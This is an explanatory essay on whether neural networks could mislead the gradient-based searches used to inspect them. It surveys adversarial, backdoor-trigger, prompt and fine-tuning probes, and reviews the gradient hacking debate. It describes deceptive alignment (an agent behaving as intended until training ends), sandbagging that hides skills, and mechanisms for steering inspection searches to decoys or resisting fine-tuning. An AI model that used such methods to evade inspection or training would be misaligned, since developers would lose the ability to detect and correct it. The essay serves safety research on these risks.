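# Could a neural network shape its loss landscape to mislead the searches used to inspect it?

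## Probes that search by optimization, and the landscapes they search

An optimization-based probe inspects a neural network by searching, usually with gradients, for an input or a weight change with some chosen property. Researchers use such probes to find images that a classifier gets wrong, prompts that draw harmful text from a language model, phrases that trigger a planted behaviour, and skills that a model has but does not display. These probes all rely on the assumption that following the slope of some score leads to the target, if it exists. A network whose weights broke this assumption could pass an inspection that it ought to fail. An engineer might design such weights deliberately, or training might produce them without anyone intending it.

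### Loss, gradient and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each label. A language model takes in a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. A loss is a number that measures how bad the output is. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the right answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

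The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that number alone increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every number a small step against its slope, recomputes the slopes, and repeats. Training a network is mostly this procedure, applied to the weights over many examples. Gradient ascent moves the numbers in the opposite direction, to increase the loss. The gradient depends only on the immediate neighbourhood, so a higher hill on the far side of a valley has no effect on it.

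We write the loss as L(θ, x), where θ is all the weights and x is the input. Some of the formulas also need the correct label y, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) include as a third argument, L(θ, x, y), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

### Two landscapes

A network's input space is the set of all inputs it can receive, and its weight space is the set of all settings of its weights. A loss landscape is the value of a loss or score as a function of either the input or the weights, whichever is varying. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) calls these the "input loss landscape" and the "weight loss landscape". Both come from the same formula, but the network's relation to each is very different.

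The weights θ determine the whole input-space landscape, because they fix the value of L(θ, x) for every input x, including the vast majority that nobody will ever try. Changing θ therefore changes the landscape.

In weight space, however, the architecture, training data and loss function together fix the loss L for every possible setting of the weights θ before training begins. A network has one setting of θ, so it is a single point on the loss surface and does not change that surface. The Alignment Forum post *towards deconfusing gradient hacking* treats this as the starting point for any clear discussion of the subject, because people easily slip into talking as if the surface itself moved.

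*Thoughts on gradient hacking* describes models making decisions "for the purpose of affecting their loss landscapes". This is compatible with the full landscape being fixed, because some weights can shape the slice of it that other weights move through. *towards deconfusing gradient hacking* calls such a slice a partial loss landscape. Suppose a network with two weights, a and b, multiplies its input by ab and is trained to return 1 for the input 1. With squared error, the loss is (ab − 1)². The best value of b is 1 when a is held at 1, and 0.5 when a is held at 2. Changing a therefore changes the partial landscape for b, while the full surface (ab − 1)² stays the same. Gradient descent will normally move a along with b.

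However, the full landscape can change during training if the model's behaviour influences its training data. This can happen in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions, and in continual learning, where new training data keep arriving.

Even on a fixed surface, the result of a search can depend on where the network starts. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* points out that a network with ReLUs, a common type of unit, computes the same function if one layer's weights are multiplied by ten and the next layer's are divided by ten. The two-weight network has the same property. It doubles every input both when a = 1 and b = 2 and when a = 10 and b = 0.2, so no test of inputs and outputs could distinguish the two settings. But after one step of gradient descent with step size 0.01, the first network multiplies inputs by 1.90 and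 the second multiplies them by zero. An inspection that retrains the network can therefore get different results from two networks that behave identically, without either network having to alter the landscape.

### What each probe varies

| Probe | What it varies | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial search | A small change to one input | A wrong answer |
| Feature visualization | A whole image, starting from noise | The strongest response of one unit |
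| Trigger search | A patch or phrase added to many inputs | A planted behaviour |
| Prompt search | The tokens of a prompt | A specified bad output |
| Red-teaming by an attacker model | Messages or documents that the target reads | A failure of the target |
| Fine-tuning | The target's own weights | A hidden skill |

An adversarial example is an input with a slight alteration that makes the network get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which needs a single gradient computation:

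x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the pixels, sign keeps only the plus or minus of each slope, and ε is the size of the change. Every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%. The method works to the extent that the loss rises in a roughly straight line over the whole distance ε.

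Projected gradient descent, or PGD, needs that straight line only over a short step, and takes many of them. In the form that Mądry and colleagues use, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π returns any point that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Despite the name, the search climbs: it descends the negative of the loss.

Feature visualization uses much the same method to see what some part of a network responds to. If f(x) is the activation of one unit, each step is xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α∇f(xₜ). *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on the technique, notes that adversarial search also raises a unit's activation, and that one difference is the starting image. *Feature Visualization* (2017) starts from random noise. Without constraints, its method mostly produces static that strongly activates the unit but means nothing to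 a person, so practitioners add constraints, such as jittering or rotating the image slightly before each step.

Trigger search looks for backdoors, which are behaviours that somebody plants during training and that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner of a photograph. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) credits Wang and colleagues with the first method for reconstructing triggers, Neural Cleanse. It optimizes a mask m, which selects the pixels to overwrite, and a pattern p to put there. The altered image is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p, and the search minimizes the size of the mask plus L(θ, x′, y*), where y* is a candidate target label. It runs once for every label, and if one label needs a far smaller mask than the rest, the inspector concludes that the network has a backdoor. This conclusion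 depends on an assumption about the shape of the input-space landscape. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) observes that the method amounts to looking for the smallest adversarial patch, and that it relies on an unstated expectation that such patches are big in clean networks and small in backdoored ones.

For language models, the trigger is a string of tokens. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) defines the task as finding the string that makes the output as malicious as possible when placed before a prompt. *Patronus* (2025) uses gradients to choose which words to swap in. Sampling text from the model is a poor substitute for this kind of search. When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested sampling on a model with a planted Harry Potter backdoor, only one of 512 random generations was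 related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it.

Prompt search does not assume that anyone planted anything in the model. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) look for a prompt and an output that together score high on some measure of bad behaviour, where the model actually completes the prompt with that output. The search is hard because such pairs are rare and tokens are discrete. With no points between tokens, a gradient can only estimate how swapping one for another would change the score. Their algorithm, ARCA, changes one token at a time. It uses gradients to roughly rank every token in the vocabulary, computes the exact score for the most promising few, and keeps the best. It found hundreds of prompts that led GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to make toxic statements about celebrities.

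Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults, and the attacker can itself be a language model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning against a population of defender models, all of them learning at the same time. The attacker never sees the target's gradients, so useless gradients would not hinder it directly. It sends a limited number of queries and revises its attack based on what the target did and, often, the probabilities of the target's tokens. In a test with a different, untrained attacker, revising an attack based on earlier replies succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts. This too is a search that follows feedback across the input space, and misleading replies might hinder it.

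Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, is the only probe here that changes the target's weights. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then used fine-tuning to try to recover the skill without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often restored most of the skill, while a multiple-choice test took a few hundred. Demonstrations that were often wrong, or that the model could not imitate well, recovered less of it, even in large numbers.

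In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models, some of which hid skills, and another team had to identify those. Training on one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every model that was hiding skills. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't, and the second team classified only two of the five correctly even when using this method. Fine-tuning therefore seems much better at removing concealment than at proving that a model was concealing anything.

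### Robustness, masking and steering

A search may find nothing because the network is robust, meaning that no input or weight change within the permitted range has the property in question. It may also find nothing because of masking, where such a change exists but the gradients do not lead the search to it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use "gradient masking", a term from earlier work, for defences that lack useful gradients. They also describe searches that get stuck at a local optimum, a point better than its surroundings but not the best overall. Steering goes further than masking by leading the search to a particular decoy. An inspector may well retry a search that has merely stalled, but is less likely to retry one that ends at a decoy, because the decoy looks like a result.

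A landscape with only one dimension is enough to show all this. Let the input x run from 1 to 11, and let the score be

S(x) = 4 − (x − 3)² for x up to 5

S(x) = 9 − (x − 8)² for x above 5

The landscape has a hill of height 4 at x = 3, a hill of height 9 at x = 8, and a valley of height 0 between them at x = 5. If any score above 6 is a failure that the inspector needs to know about, then every x between about 6.3 and 9.7 is a failure.

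The inspector always starts at x = 2 and uses gradient ascent with a step size of 0.25. The slope there is 2 × (3 − 2) = 2, so the first step goes to 2.5. The next steps go to 2.75 and 2.875, each covering half of the remaining distance to 3. The score rises from 3 to 3.75, then 3.94, then 3.98, and settles at 4. It has improved at every step and levelled off, as it would in a successful search, and the network passes.

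If the higher hill is flattened to zero and nothing else changes, the network is robust, since no input scores above 4. The search from x = 2 still visits the same points and returns the same scores. A single run from a known start therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, however many steps it takes. The numbers 3, 4, 8 and 9 stand in for the weights, and anyone who knew where inspectors start could choose the 3 and the 4 to keep the search on the lower hill.

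Restarting the search at x = 6 reveals the higher hill. The slope there is 4, and the search moves to 7, 7.5 and 7.75, with scores of 8, 8.75 and 8.94. The first step is enough to show that the earlier search failed. Every start above 5 leads to the higher hill, so these starts make up its basin of attraction. A start chosen uniformly at random from the whole range reaches that hill 60% of the time, and five independent starts all miss it about 1% of the time.

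How well this remedy works on real networks depends on where the restarts begin and how many dimensions the search has. The example makes both easy. If every restart began between 1.5 and 2.5, even a thousand of them would all climb the decoy. Feature visualization is vulnerable to this because its starting noise comes from a known distribution. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) used that knowledge in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* to lead the search to a picture of their choosing. Dimension matters because an image has many thousands of directions. Even with only 100 independent directions, if the higher hill's basin covered 60% of the range along each, a random start would land in it with probability 0.6¹⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10²².

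Measurements on ordinary image networks are more encouraging than that arithmetic. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They noted that isolated maxima with much higher values could still exist, but would be hard to find with gradients. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially against models trained for robustness. Changing how the search represents the image can also help. According to *Feature Visualization*, describing an image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels leaves the peaks where they are but changes the sizes of their basins, so a search from the same start can end on a different peak.

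### Three origins of a misleading landscape

If a network misleads a search, how it came to do so matters as much as the fact that it does. An engineered landscape is trained in on purpose by a person, as Bareeva and colleagues did. A by-product landscape results from training that had some other aim. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) gives the standard example: when a network trains on single-step attacks such as FGSM, the training loss can be equally low whether the network has no damaging inputs nearby or has a loss surface that a linear approximation fits so badly that the attack misses the damaging inputs that remain. A self-directed landscape would be one that the network brought about for its own ends. Gradient hacking is the hypothesis that this could happen during training, with the network acting so that gradient descent updates it in a way that serves its own objective.

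Evidence that a misleading landscape can arise in one of these ways is not evidence that it can arise in the next. An engineered case proves that weights producing such a landscape exist and that an optimizer can reach them when the loss rewards them. Ordinary training has no such term in its loss, and those weights may be a tiny part of weight space. A by-product case shows that training can reach them without that term, but only under the pressures that were present. In the FGSM example, the search was itself part of training, so every update depended on how well the attack did. Self-directed shaping would also require the network to represent the probe, have an objective of its own, and connect the two, none of which is needed in the engineered or by-product cases.

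The same caution applies to tests of the probes. Taylor and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may recover a hidden skill more easily from models trained to hide it behind a password than from models that hide it because of goals that emerged in training. Their success with a single demonstration came from models deliberately trained to hide a skill, and it is still unknown how models that do so because of their own goals would respond.

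## The arguments for and against gradient hacking

Gradient hacking is the best-known proposal for how a network could create a misleading loss landscape to serve its own goals. It concerns weight space, since the network would have to mislead the optimizer that trains it. This is hard because the updates the network would need to steer can also rewrite the part of it that does the steering. People have debated the idea since 2019, mostly through theoretical arguments.

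### Optimizers inside networks

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but searches for nothing, so it is not an optimizer. Gradient descent searches through settings of a network's weights, so it counts as an optimizer, called the base optimizer, and the loss it minimizes is the base objective. If the network it finds also runs a search, such as a planning algorithm that compares predicted outcomes, that network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective of its search is the mesa-objective.

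Nobody specifies the mesa-objective directly. Training selects a network for its behaviour, so the network can end up with any objective that leads to good behaviour on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach doors" and "reach red things" earn the same reward in those mazes, and the difference shows only when the agent meets a blue door.

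More varied training would normally correct a mismatch between the base objective and the agent's own objective. "Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the term "deceptive alignment" for a case in which it would not. The paper describes an agent on a small grid that plays five episodes. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Training can change the agent after each of the first two episodes, but not later. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its own objective and can reach B in the other three. An agent that knew all this would behave as its developers intended until training ended.

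Gradient hacking requires an objective that extends across weight updates, some model of the base objective and of being selected for it, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. There is evidence for a much more modest kind of inner optimization. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes that training on next-token prediction installs a gradient-based learning procedure inside a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The procedure would fit a small linear model to the sequence so far and use it to predict what comes next. Its objective is prediction error on the current sequence, which does not depend on what happens to the network's weights afterwards.

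### A network that fails when its objective changes

A deceptively aligned network would have a reason to protect its mesa-objective from gradient descent. A footnote in the 2019 paper suggested it might do so by making itself more brittle if its objective changed. Evan Hubinger expanded the footnote into a post, *Gradient hacking*, later that year.

In this mechanism, the network checks whether its own objective meets some criterion and performs very badly if it does not. Changing any one weight that encodes the objective, while holding the rest fixed, would make the check fail and raise the loss, so gradient descent should leave those weights alone. Hubinger argued that the network needs only "a ridge in the loss landscape" beside its current position and does not have to alter any minimum of the loss. He conceded that if the network ever actually failed, gradient descent would probably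 remove the check, so the scheme depends on the network never failing.

Hubinger worried most that a network would use gradient hacking to hide from inspection. Suppose a transparency tool takes so many resources that a developer can run it only once, at the end of training. A deceptive network might steer its updates so that it ended up behaving the same way out of fixed habit, with no reasoning about deception left for the tool to find. For instance, if it could write notes and read them later, it might write down a commitment and have a policy of following such commitments. Hubinger proposed inspecting the network throughout training.

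*Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* shows why the check doesn't work. The slope of the loss with respect to a weight θ is the limit of (L(θ + h) − L(θ))/h as h shrinks to zero, and the slope exists only if the limit is the same for positive and negative h. So if a tiny increase in the weight raises the loss, a tiny decrease must lower it by about the same amount. A smooth loss cannot rise steeply on both sides of a point. It can be flat there or have a cliff a short distance away, but in either case the check adds nothing to the gradient at the point itself. According to the post, Hubinger said by email in November 2022 that he no longer endorsed his example.

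A gradual version holds up a little better. In *3 levels of threat obfuscation*, the network compares its policy with a reference policy that suits its goals, and sabotages its own performance more as the two diverge. The first small step meets no resistance, but later ones do. Two weights are enough to show what happens next. Let m be the weight that sets the objective and r the reference copy that the check compares it with. The task favours m = 1, and the sabotage adds a penalty for any difference between the two:

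L = (m − 1)² + 10(m − r)²

Both weights start at 0. If r were fixed, m would settle at 1/11, or about 0.09, and the penalty would have mostly prevented the change. But training changes r too. The penalty pulls m back towards r and pulls r forward towards m by the same amount, so the two pulls cancel in the sum m + r, which keeps rising until m reaches 1. With a step size of 0.01, m passes 0.9 after about 230 steps, compared with about 115 without the penalty. The penalty halves the speed of the change and ends up protecting the new objective instead of the old one.

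The cancellation holds for any penalty that depends only on the difference between m and r, whether or not the loss is smooth. This includes a penalty with a sharp corner at m = r, which ReLU units can produce and which the argument from derivatives does not cover.

### Two functions on weight space

Leo Gao's *towards deconfusing gradient hacking*, which takes the full landscape as fixed, treats the base objective and the mesa-objective as two functions from weight space to the real numbers:

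L: Θ → ℝ and M: Θ → ℝ

Here Θ is weight space, and L already includes the training data. Gradient descent follows L downhill and makes no use of M. A gradient hacker is a region of Θ from which the path down L also tends to improve M. If M is to be minimized and the steps are very small, M changes at the rate −∇M · ∇L, so it improves only while the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees.

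Gao sorts all possible gradient hackers into three kinds. A convergent gradient hacker ends at a local minimum of L that happens to be good for M. A nonconvergent one avoids minima by exploiting a defect in the optimizer. A nonstationary one relies on L changing during training. Anyone who proposes a mechanism has to say which kind it is, and Hubinger's original story is hard to classify until someone does.

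The convergent kind needs no defect. Gao imagines a loss with two minima. At one, the model always answers well and the loss is 0. At the other, the model answers well 99% of the time and does something dangerous the other 1%, and the loss is 0.1. Training might settle in the worse one. Even a global minimum may not be safe. A network could classify handwritten digits perfectly and also contain a circuit that produces a harmful plan if the input encodes the factors of a certain very large number. No training image contains those factors, so the loss is the same with or without the circuit. Gao suspects, without a rigorous argument, that neither case is common in practice. Poor local minima seem to be rare in networks with very many weights, and the gradient cannot build a circuit that never affects the loss.

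The possible defects include rounding errors in the computed gradient and regions where training progresses extremely slowly. Developers often stop training large models before they converge because that makes better use of computing power, so a run might end before the model leaves a slow region.

### Attempts to build one by hand

Before arriving at this formulation, Gao and others from EleutherAI, an open research group, tried to write down the weights of a working gradient hacker. In their design, described in *Obstacles to gradient hacking*, an honest subnetwork does the main task, and two functions turn each training input into a question and an answer for a malicious subnetwork. If the inputs were scientific papers, for example, one function could pick out the body and the other the abstract, and the malicious subnetwork would have to learn to summarize. An enforcement mechanism spoils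 the honest subnetwork's output whenever the malicious one does badly, so gradient descent on the main loss has to train both.

The design fails for the same reason that r moved in the two-weight example. Unless something shields the two functions and the enforcement mechanism from updates, training pushes the second task towards an easier one, and eventually towards a constant, and switches off the enforcement. But gradients must pass through the enforcement mechanism for the malicious subnetwork to learn anything.

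The group considered several ways a circuit could be protected from gradient descent. Multiplying a circuit's output by zero protects the circuit completely, but also stops it from affecting anything. A staircase function has zero slope on every step and still lets information through, but the group saw no reason why gradient descent would learn one or keep it. Making a useful part of the network depend on the circuit might hold the circuit in place, but gradient descent could then change the circuit to improve the useful part. Very small gradients might round to zero. Some architectures have fixed structures that come close to protecting a circuit, but not reliably. The group found neither an example nor a proof that none exists.

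In the comments, a reader suggested redundancy. If two copies of a circuit can each produce the effect alone, changing only one makes no difference, so the slopes for both should be near zero. Gao replied with a short proof. Let C(u, v) be any smooth function that combines the outputs of the two copies, and suppose both of its slopes are zero whenever u = v. The slope of C(x, x) with respect to x is the sum of those two slopes, so it is zero everywhere, and C(x, x) is constant. Copies that agree therefore cannot influence the output. The reader objected that the proposal involved no dedicated combining function, and the discussion ended there.

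There has been at least one small experiment. A commenter on Hubinger's post trained a digit classifier to mistake one digit for another, something like 3s for 8s, while also training its gradients on those digits to be zero. The commenter hoped the mistake would survive further training, but ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels fixed it, although the commenter had not tried very hard to make it last.

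*A toy model of gradient hacking* does get gradient descent to prefer the worse of two components, at least on paper. A good component with zero loss has a share w of a mixture, and a bad component has the remaining 1 − w. The bad component can read w, and adjusts its own loss to

f(w) = (ε + δ)/(1 − w) − δ

where ε and δ are small positive numbers. The total loss is (1 − w) · f(w), which simplifies to ε + δw. It rises as the good component's share grows, because the bad component's sabotage increases faster than its share falls. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the total is 0.10 when the good component has no share, 0.15 when it has half, and 0.19 when it has nine tenths. Gradient descent on w therefore drives the good component out.

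Only w is trainable in this model. If δ were trainable too, gradient descent would reduce it, because the slope of the total loss with respect to δ is w, which is positive. Starting from w = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, with the same very small step size for both, w falls only to 0.49 before the sabotage is gone. The model also assumes that the loss of a mixture is the weighted average of its components' losses. A commenter pointed out that averaging two predictors, one always 1 too low and the other always 1 too high, gives a perfect predictor, and the model's author conceded that the model did not fit that task.

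The 2023 post *Challenge* called for either an example of a gradient hacker or a proof that none can exist under stated conditions. The network must read its own weights as inputs, and some part of it must compute the gradient. It must also have a target setting of the weights that is not the global optimum, and training from anywhere near that target must lead back to it. One proposed solution was a layer that estimates the gradient and connects to nothing. If that layer's weights can vary, nothing returns them to the target, and fixing them is something of a cheat. Another was a network with all its weights at zero, but on most datasets a small change to the weights would start it learning. No reply was accepted as a solution.

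### Five properties of gradient descent

*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, tries to explain these failures. Its writer had also tried and failed to build toy examples, though the post acknowledges that this might reflect a lack of ingenuity. The post covers supervised learning on data drawn independently from a fixed distribution. It argues that a gradient hacker would need to defeat five properties of idealized gradient descent. Real training departs from each of them to some extent.

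Gradient descent updates every weight at once. Suppose a circuit H makes another part of the network, X, produce wrong outputs. Gradient descent will degrade H's internal representations, disrupt its inputs, weaken its connection to X, make X less sensitive to H, and reduce X's influence on the final output. H persists only if it withstands all of these changes together. The exceptions are weights that the gradient does not reach. Some architectures contain stop-gradients, which pass values forward but block the gradient on its way back, and others contain steps with no useful derivative, such as choosing a discrete token. Conjecture expects gradient hackers to form around such places if they form at all, but developers know where these places are because they put them there.

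**Gradient descent takes the steepest direction.** A genetic algorithm keeps any change that makes a network better overall, so a harmful circuit can survive if the same change adds a useful one. Gradient descent separates the two and improves each as fast as it can. But which direction is steepest depends on how the weights are scaled. In the earlier network that multiplies its input by ab, with a = 10 and b = 0.2, the slope for b is fifty times the slope for a, so a hardly moves. A circuit in a badly scaled or very flat region could last a long time for the same reason. Conjecture argues that optimizers that correct for scale and curvature remove this protection, so better optimizers are also safer.

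**Plain gradient descent keeps no memory.** Each update depends only on the current gradients, so a circuit is not protected because it lowered the loss earlier or will lower it later. In practice, most training uses momentum, which Conjecture does not discuss. Momentum adds a fading total of past gradients to each step. At a common setting, a gradient counts for 35% as much after ten steps and almost nothing after a hundred. This total does not record which circuits lowered the loss, so a circuit still cannot gain protection by lowering it. Adam, a widely used optimizer, gives a circuit a better opportunity to protect itself, because it divides each weight's step by a running average of the recent size of its gradients. A burst of large gradients makes that weight's later steps smaller, and at Adam's default settings the effect takes a thousand steps or so to fade. A circuit that could cause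 such bursts might slow its own erosion, but each burst would also move the weights it was supposed to protect.

The gradient is first-order, meaning it adds up the separate effects of changing each weight and ignores how the changes interact. A tripwire that causes a disaster only when two weights change together therefore has no effect on the gradient. Gradient descent will set off the tripwire and then train away the consequences.

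The gradient depends only on infinitesimal changes to the weights, so a cliff next to their current values does not deter gradient descent. But each training step has a finite length, so training can go over the edge. The check that creates the cliff then raises the loss, and gradient descent starts to reduce the check's weights. A narrow valley is a harder case. If the loss along some direction is kz² and the step size is exactly 1/k, each step takes z to −z, and the weight jumps between the two walls without approaching the bottom. The loss stays high there, however, and every other weight that could lower it keeps moving.

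Conjecture lists two more departures, neither tied to a single property. Developers usually clip gradients, capping their total size so that one bad batch cannot ruin the network. If the cap is 1 and the step size is 0.001, plain gradient descent needs at least 100,000 steps to bring a weight of 100 down to zero, so a circuit made of enormous weights would be slow to remove. However, the same cap would have made the circuit slow to grow, and breaking it may take a much smaller change than erasing it.

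The other departure is that each update averages the gradient over a batch of examples. A circuit could in principle raise the loss on some examples and lower it on others so that the slopes for its own weights cancel. Conjecture considers this the one exception that would be hard to detect. Training logs would show constant clipping of the same weights, and developers can measure curvature. But in a network that has finished training, the slopes for every weight cancel on average, so the circuit's weights would not stand out.

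The exceptions help a circuit persist through training more than they help it control training. Gradient hacking requires a circuit to steer the updates in a particular direction, and a circuit that persists because the updates leave it unchanged has not done this.

### Models that influence their training data

The whole case assumes that the model's outputs don't affect what it trains on next. Conjecture states this assumption and names reinforcement learning and adaptive data selection as ways around its argument. Gao's nonstationary category covers cases where outputs do affect later training. In one example, people repost a language model's funny outputs online, and a later round of training on those posts makes the model funnier in the same way. Richard Ngo's 2022 post, also titled *Gradient hacking*, suggests that competing agents in a zero-sum game could agree on who wins which episodes,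 and so influence which behaviours training reinforces.

The five properties still hold for each update in these cases, but they describe how thoroughly gradient descent minimizes a given loss, and here the model partly determines that loss. Training strengthens a circuit that earns reward for the episodes it brings about, whereas it weakens one that sabotages a fixed task. This looks like the most serious gap in the case against gradient hacking, especially since developers now use reinforcement learning heavily. How a model might exploit this gap depends more on what the model knows and can do than on gradients.

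### Fine-tuning as the probe

Fine-tuning changes the target's weights, so all the objections to gradient hacking apply to a network that tries to resist fine-tuning. This is easier than in ordinary training, though, because the network only has to resist until the inspector stops. Exceptions that only slow gradient descent could be enough.

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, a post of March 2026, considers whether a model could hide a dangerous skill by arranging its weights so that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) will not bring the skill out. The post compares such a model with people who build this resistance on purpose. They control the optimizer and the data, and they train the weights directly to withstand fine-tuning, yet several hundred steps of further fine-tuning consistently undo one leading method. A model that can act only through its own outputs and internal activations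 has fewer options, so if these people cannot find resistant weights, the model probably cannot either.

The post notes that the methods may simply be immature, and that they are usually used after the main training, whereas a mesa-optimizer might arise earlier. The length of the inspection also matters, because resistance that gives way after several hundred steps would still defeat a probe that stopped after fifty. The post reports no evidence that a model has ever gradient hacked its way past fine-tuning.

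Weights with the required effect may exist. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained language models that pass standard black-box safety tests but answer harmful requests after a single gradient step on harmless data. They aimed the optimizer at exactly this result, and nobody has shown how such weights could arise otherwise.

Gradient hacking may not be the most likely reason for a fine-tuning probe to fail. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* puts more weight on ordinary causes. For example, a model might do a task best with a strategy humans don't use, so training it to imitate human demonstrations would understate what it can do. There might also be too few demonstrations.

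### Searches over inputs

When an inspector searches over inputs, the weights stay fixed. In the one-dimensional landscape with hills at 3 and 8, climbing from x = 2 to the decoy at x = 3 changes only x. The weights that create the decoy stay the same no matter how many searches the inspector runs. The strongest objection to gradient hacking, that gradient descent changes the hacker along with the rest of the network, therefore doesn't apply during the search.

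The other four properties apply to the search as well as to training, and in the search they help the network. The search always takes the steepest direction, so its path is predictable from its starting point. It has no memory, so it can't learn from earlier failures unless the inspector adds a way to do so. Masking in input space also depends on the search being unable to detect nearby cliffs, the same limitation that makes gradient descent immune to threats in weight space.

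A circuit that misleads an input search also avoids the problem of self-reference, because it only needs to respond to the input, which the network receives anyway. In the mixture model, by contrast, the bad component needed information about its own share of the network, and the 2023 challenge fed the network its own weights. The circuit also doesn't need to block gradients to its own weights while letting information through, because the search doesn't compute those gradients. A staircase in input space can hide a target for as long as the weights that produce it don't change.

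Those weights still have to survive training, and the earlier objections apply if the decoy worsens the network's answers on training inputs. That raises the loss, and gradient descent will then adjust all the weights involved to reduce the decoy's effect. A decoy doesn't raise the loss if it affects only inputs unlike any in the training data, as with the circuit that responds only to the factors of an enormous number. Feature visualization starts from random noise, which is an input of this sort. An adversarial search starts from ordinary images and stays close to them, so a decoy for that search would be harder to keep from affecting the network's ordinary task.

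The gradient does not build a decoy circuit that has no effect on the loss, or repair it when other updates disturb it. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At a rate of 0.01% per step, a weight that the gradient does not maintain halves in about 7,000 steps. Such a decoy is therefore most likely to last if it shares its weights with something useful or forms late in training.

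The objections also apply again when developers train on the inputs a probe finds, as they do when they train a classifier on adversarial examples with the correct labels. Inputs that didn't affect the loss before now do, so if the search keeps ending at a decoy, later updates will act on the decoy. But a landscape that merely weakens the search can also lower the loss, as in the earlier example of training on FGSM. The search now makes the training data depend on the network's weights, which is close to Gao's nonstationary case, and the network needs no objective of its own for this to happen.

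## What shapes a network's loss surface can take

The arguments over gradient hacking are mostly about whether training could produce a misleading landscape and keep it. Mathematicians have largely answered the separate question of whether any setting of a network's weights has such a landscape. Many different settings do, with even greater variety in input space than in weight space.

### Pictures in the loss surface

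Skorokhodov and Burtsev (2019), in *Loss Landscape Sightseeing with Multi-Point Optimization*, went looking for pictures in the loss surface of a small image classifier with about 150,000 weights. They took a flat plane through weight space, so that every point on the plane was a complete setting of the weights with its own loss. A corner w₀ and two directions u and v are enough to specify a plane. The pixel in column α and row β of a picture then corresponds to the weights

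w₀ + αu + βv

Gradient descent adjusted w₀, u and v until the loss was low at the black pixels and high at the white ones. The pictures were usually 50 pixels square, so a single plane had to pass through 2,500 networks whose losses matched the pixels.

They found every picture of reasonable size that they looked for in the loss surface. On a dataset of clothing photographs, the pictures looked almost the same when they recomputed the loss on test images not used in the search. Batch normalization, a common layer that rescales a network's activations, made random patterns much harder to fit.

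The optimizer only chose where to slice the surface, without changing the surface. With 150,000 dimensions, it had a great many slices to choose from. So the experiment shows how varied the surface is, but gives no reason to think ordinary training would ever visit these planes.

### A proof for every low-dimensional pattern

Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Deep Neural Network's Loss Surface Contains Every Low-dimensional Pattern* that a large enough network's loss surface contains any smooth, low-dimensional pattern, whatever the dataset. For a pattern with z dimensions, their Theorem 1 guarantees that the network's weight space has a z-dimensional slice on which the loss matches the pattern as closely as desired, apart from a constant added everywhere.

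The proof starts with the network's first layer, which multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of biases b, giving Wx + b. If W is zero, the input has no effect. The first z biases serve as the coordinates h of the slice, and the other biases are set to zero. The remaining layers then receive only h, so they return the same prediction p(h) for every example in the dataset. By the universal approximation theorem, a large enough network can match any continuous function on a bounded region to any accuracy, so p(h) can be whatever the pattern requires.

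Suppose the loss is squared error and half the labels are 0 and half are 1. A constant prediction p then costs

½p² + ½(1 − p)² = p² − p + ½

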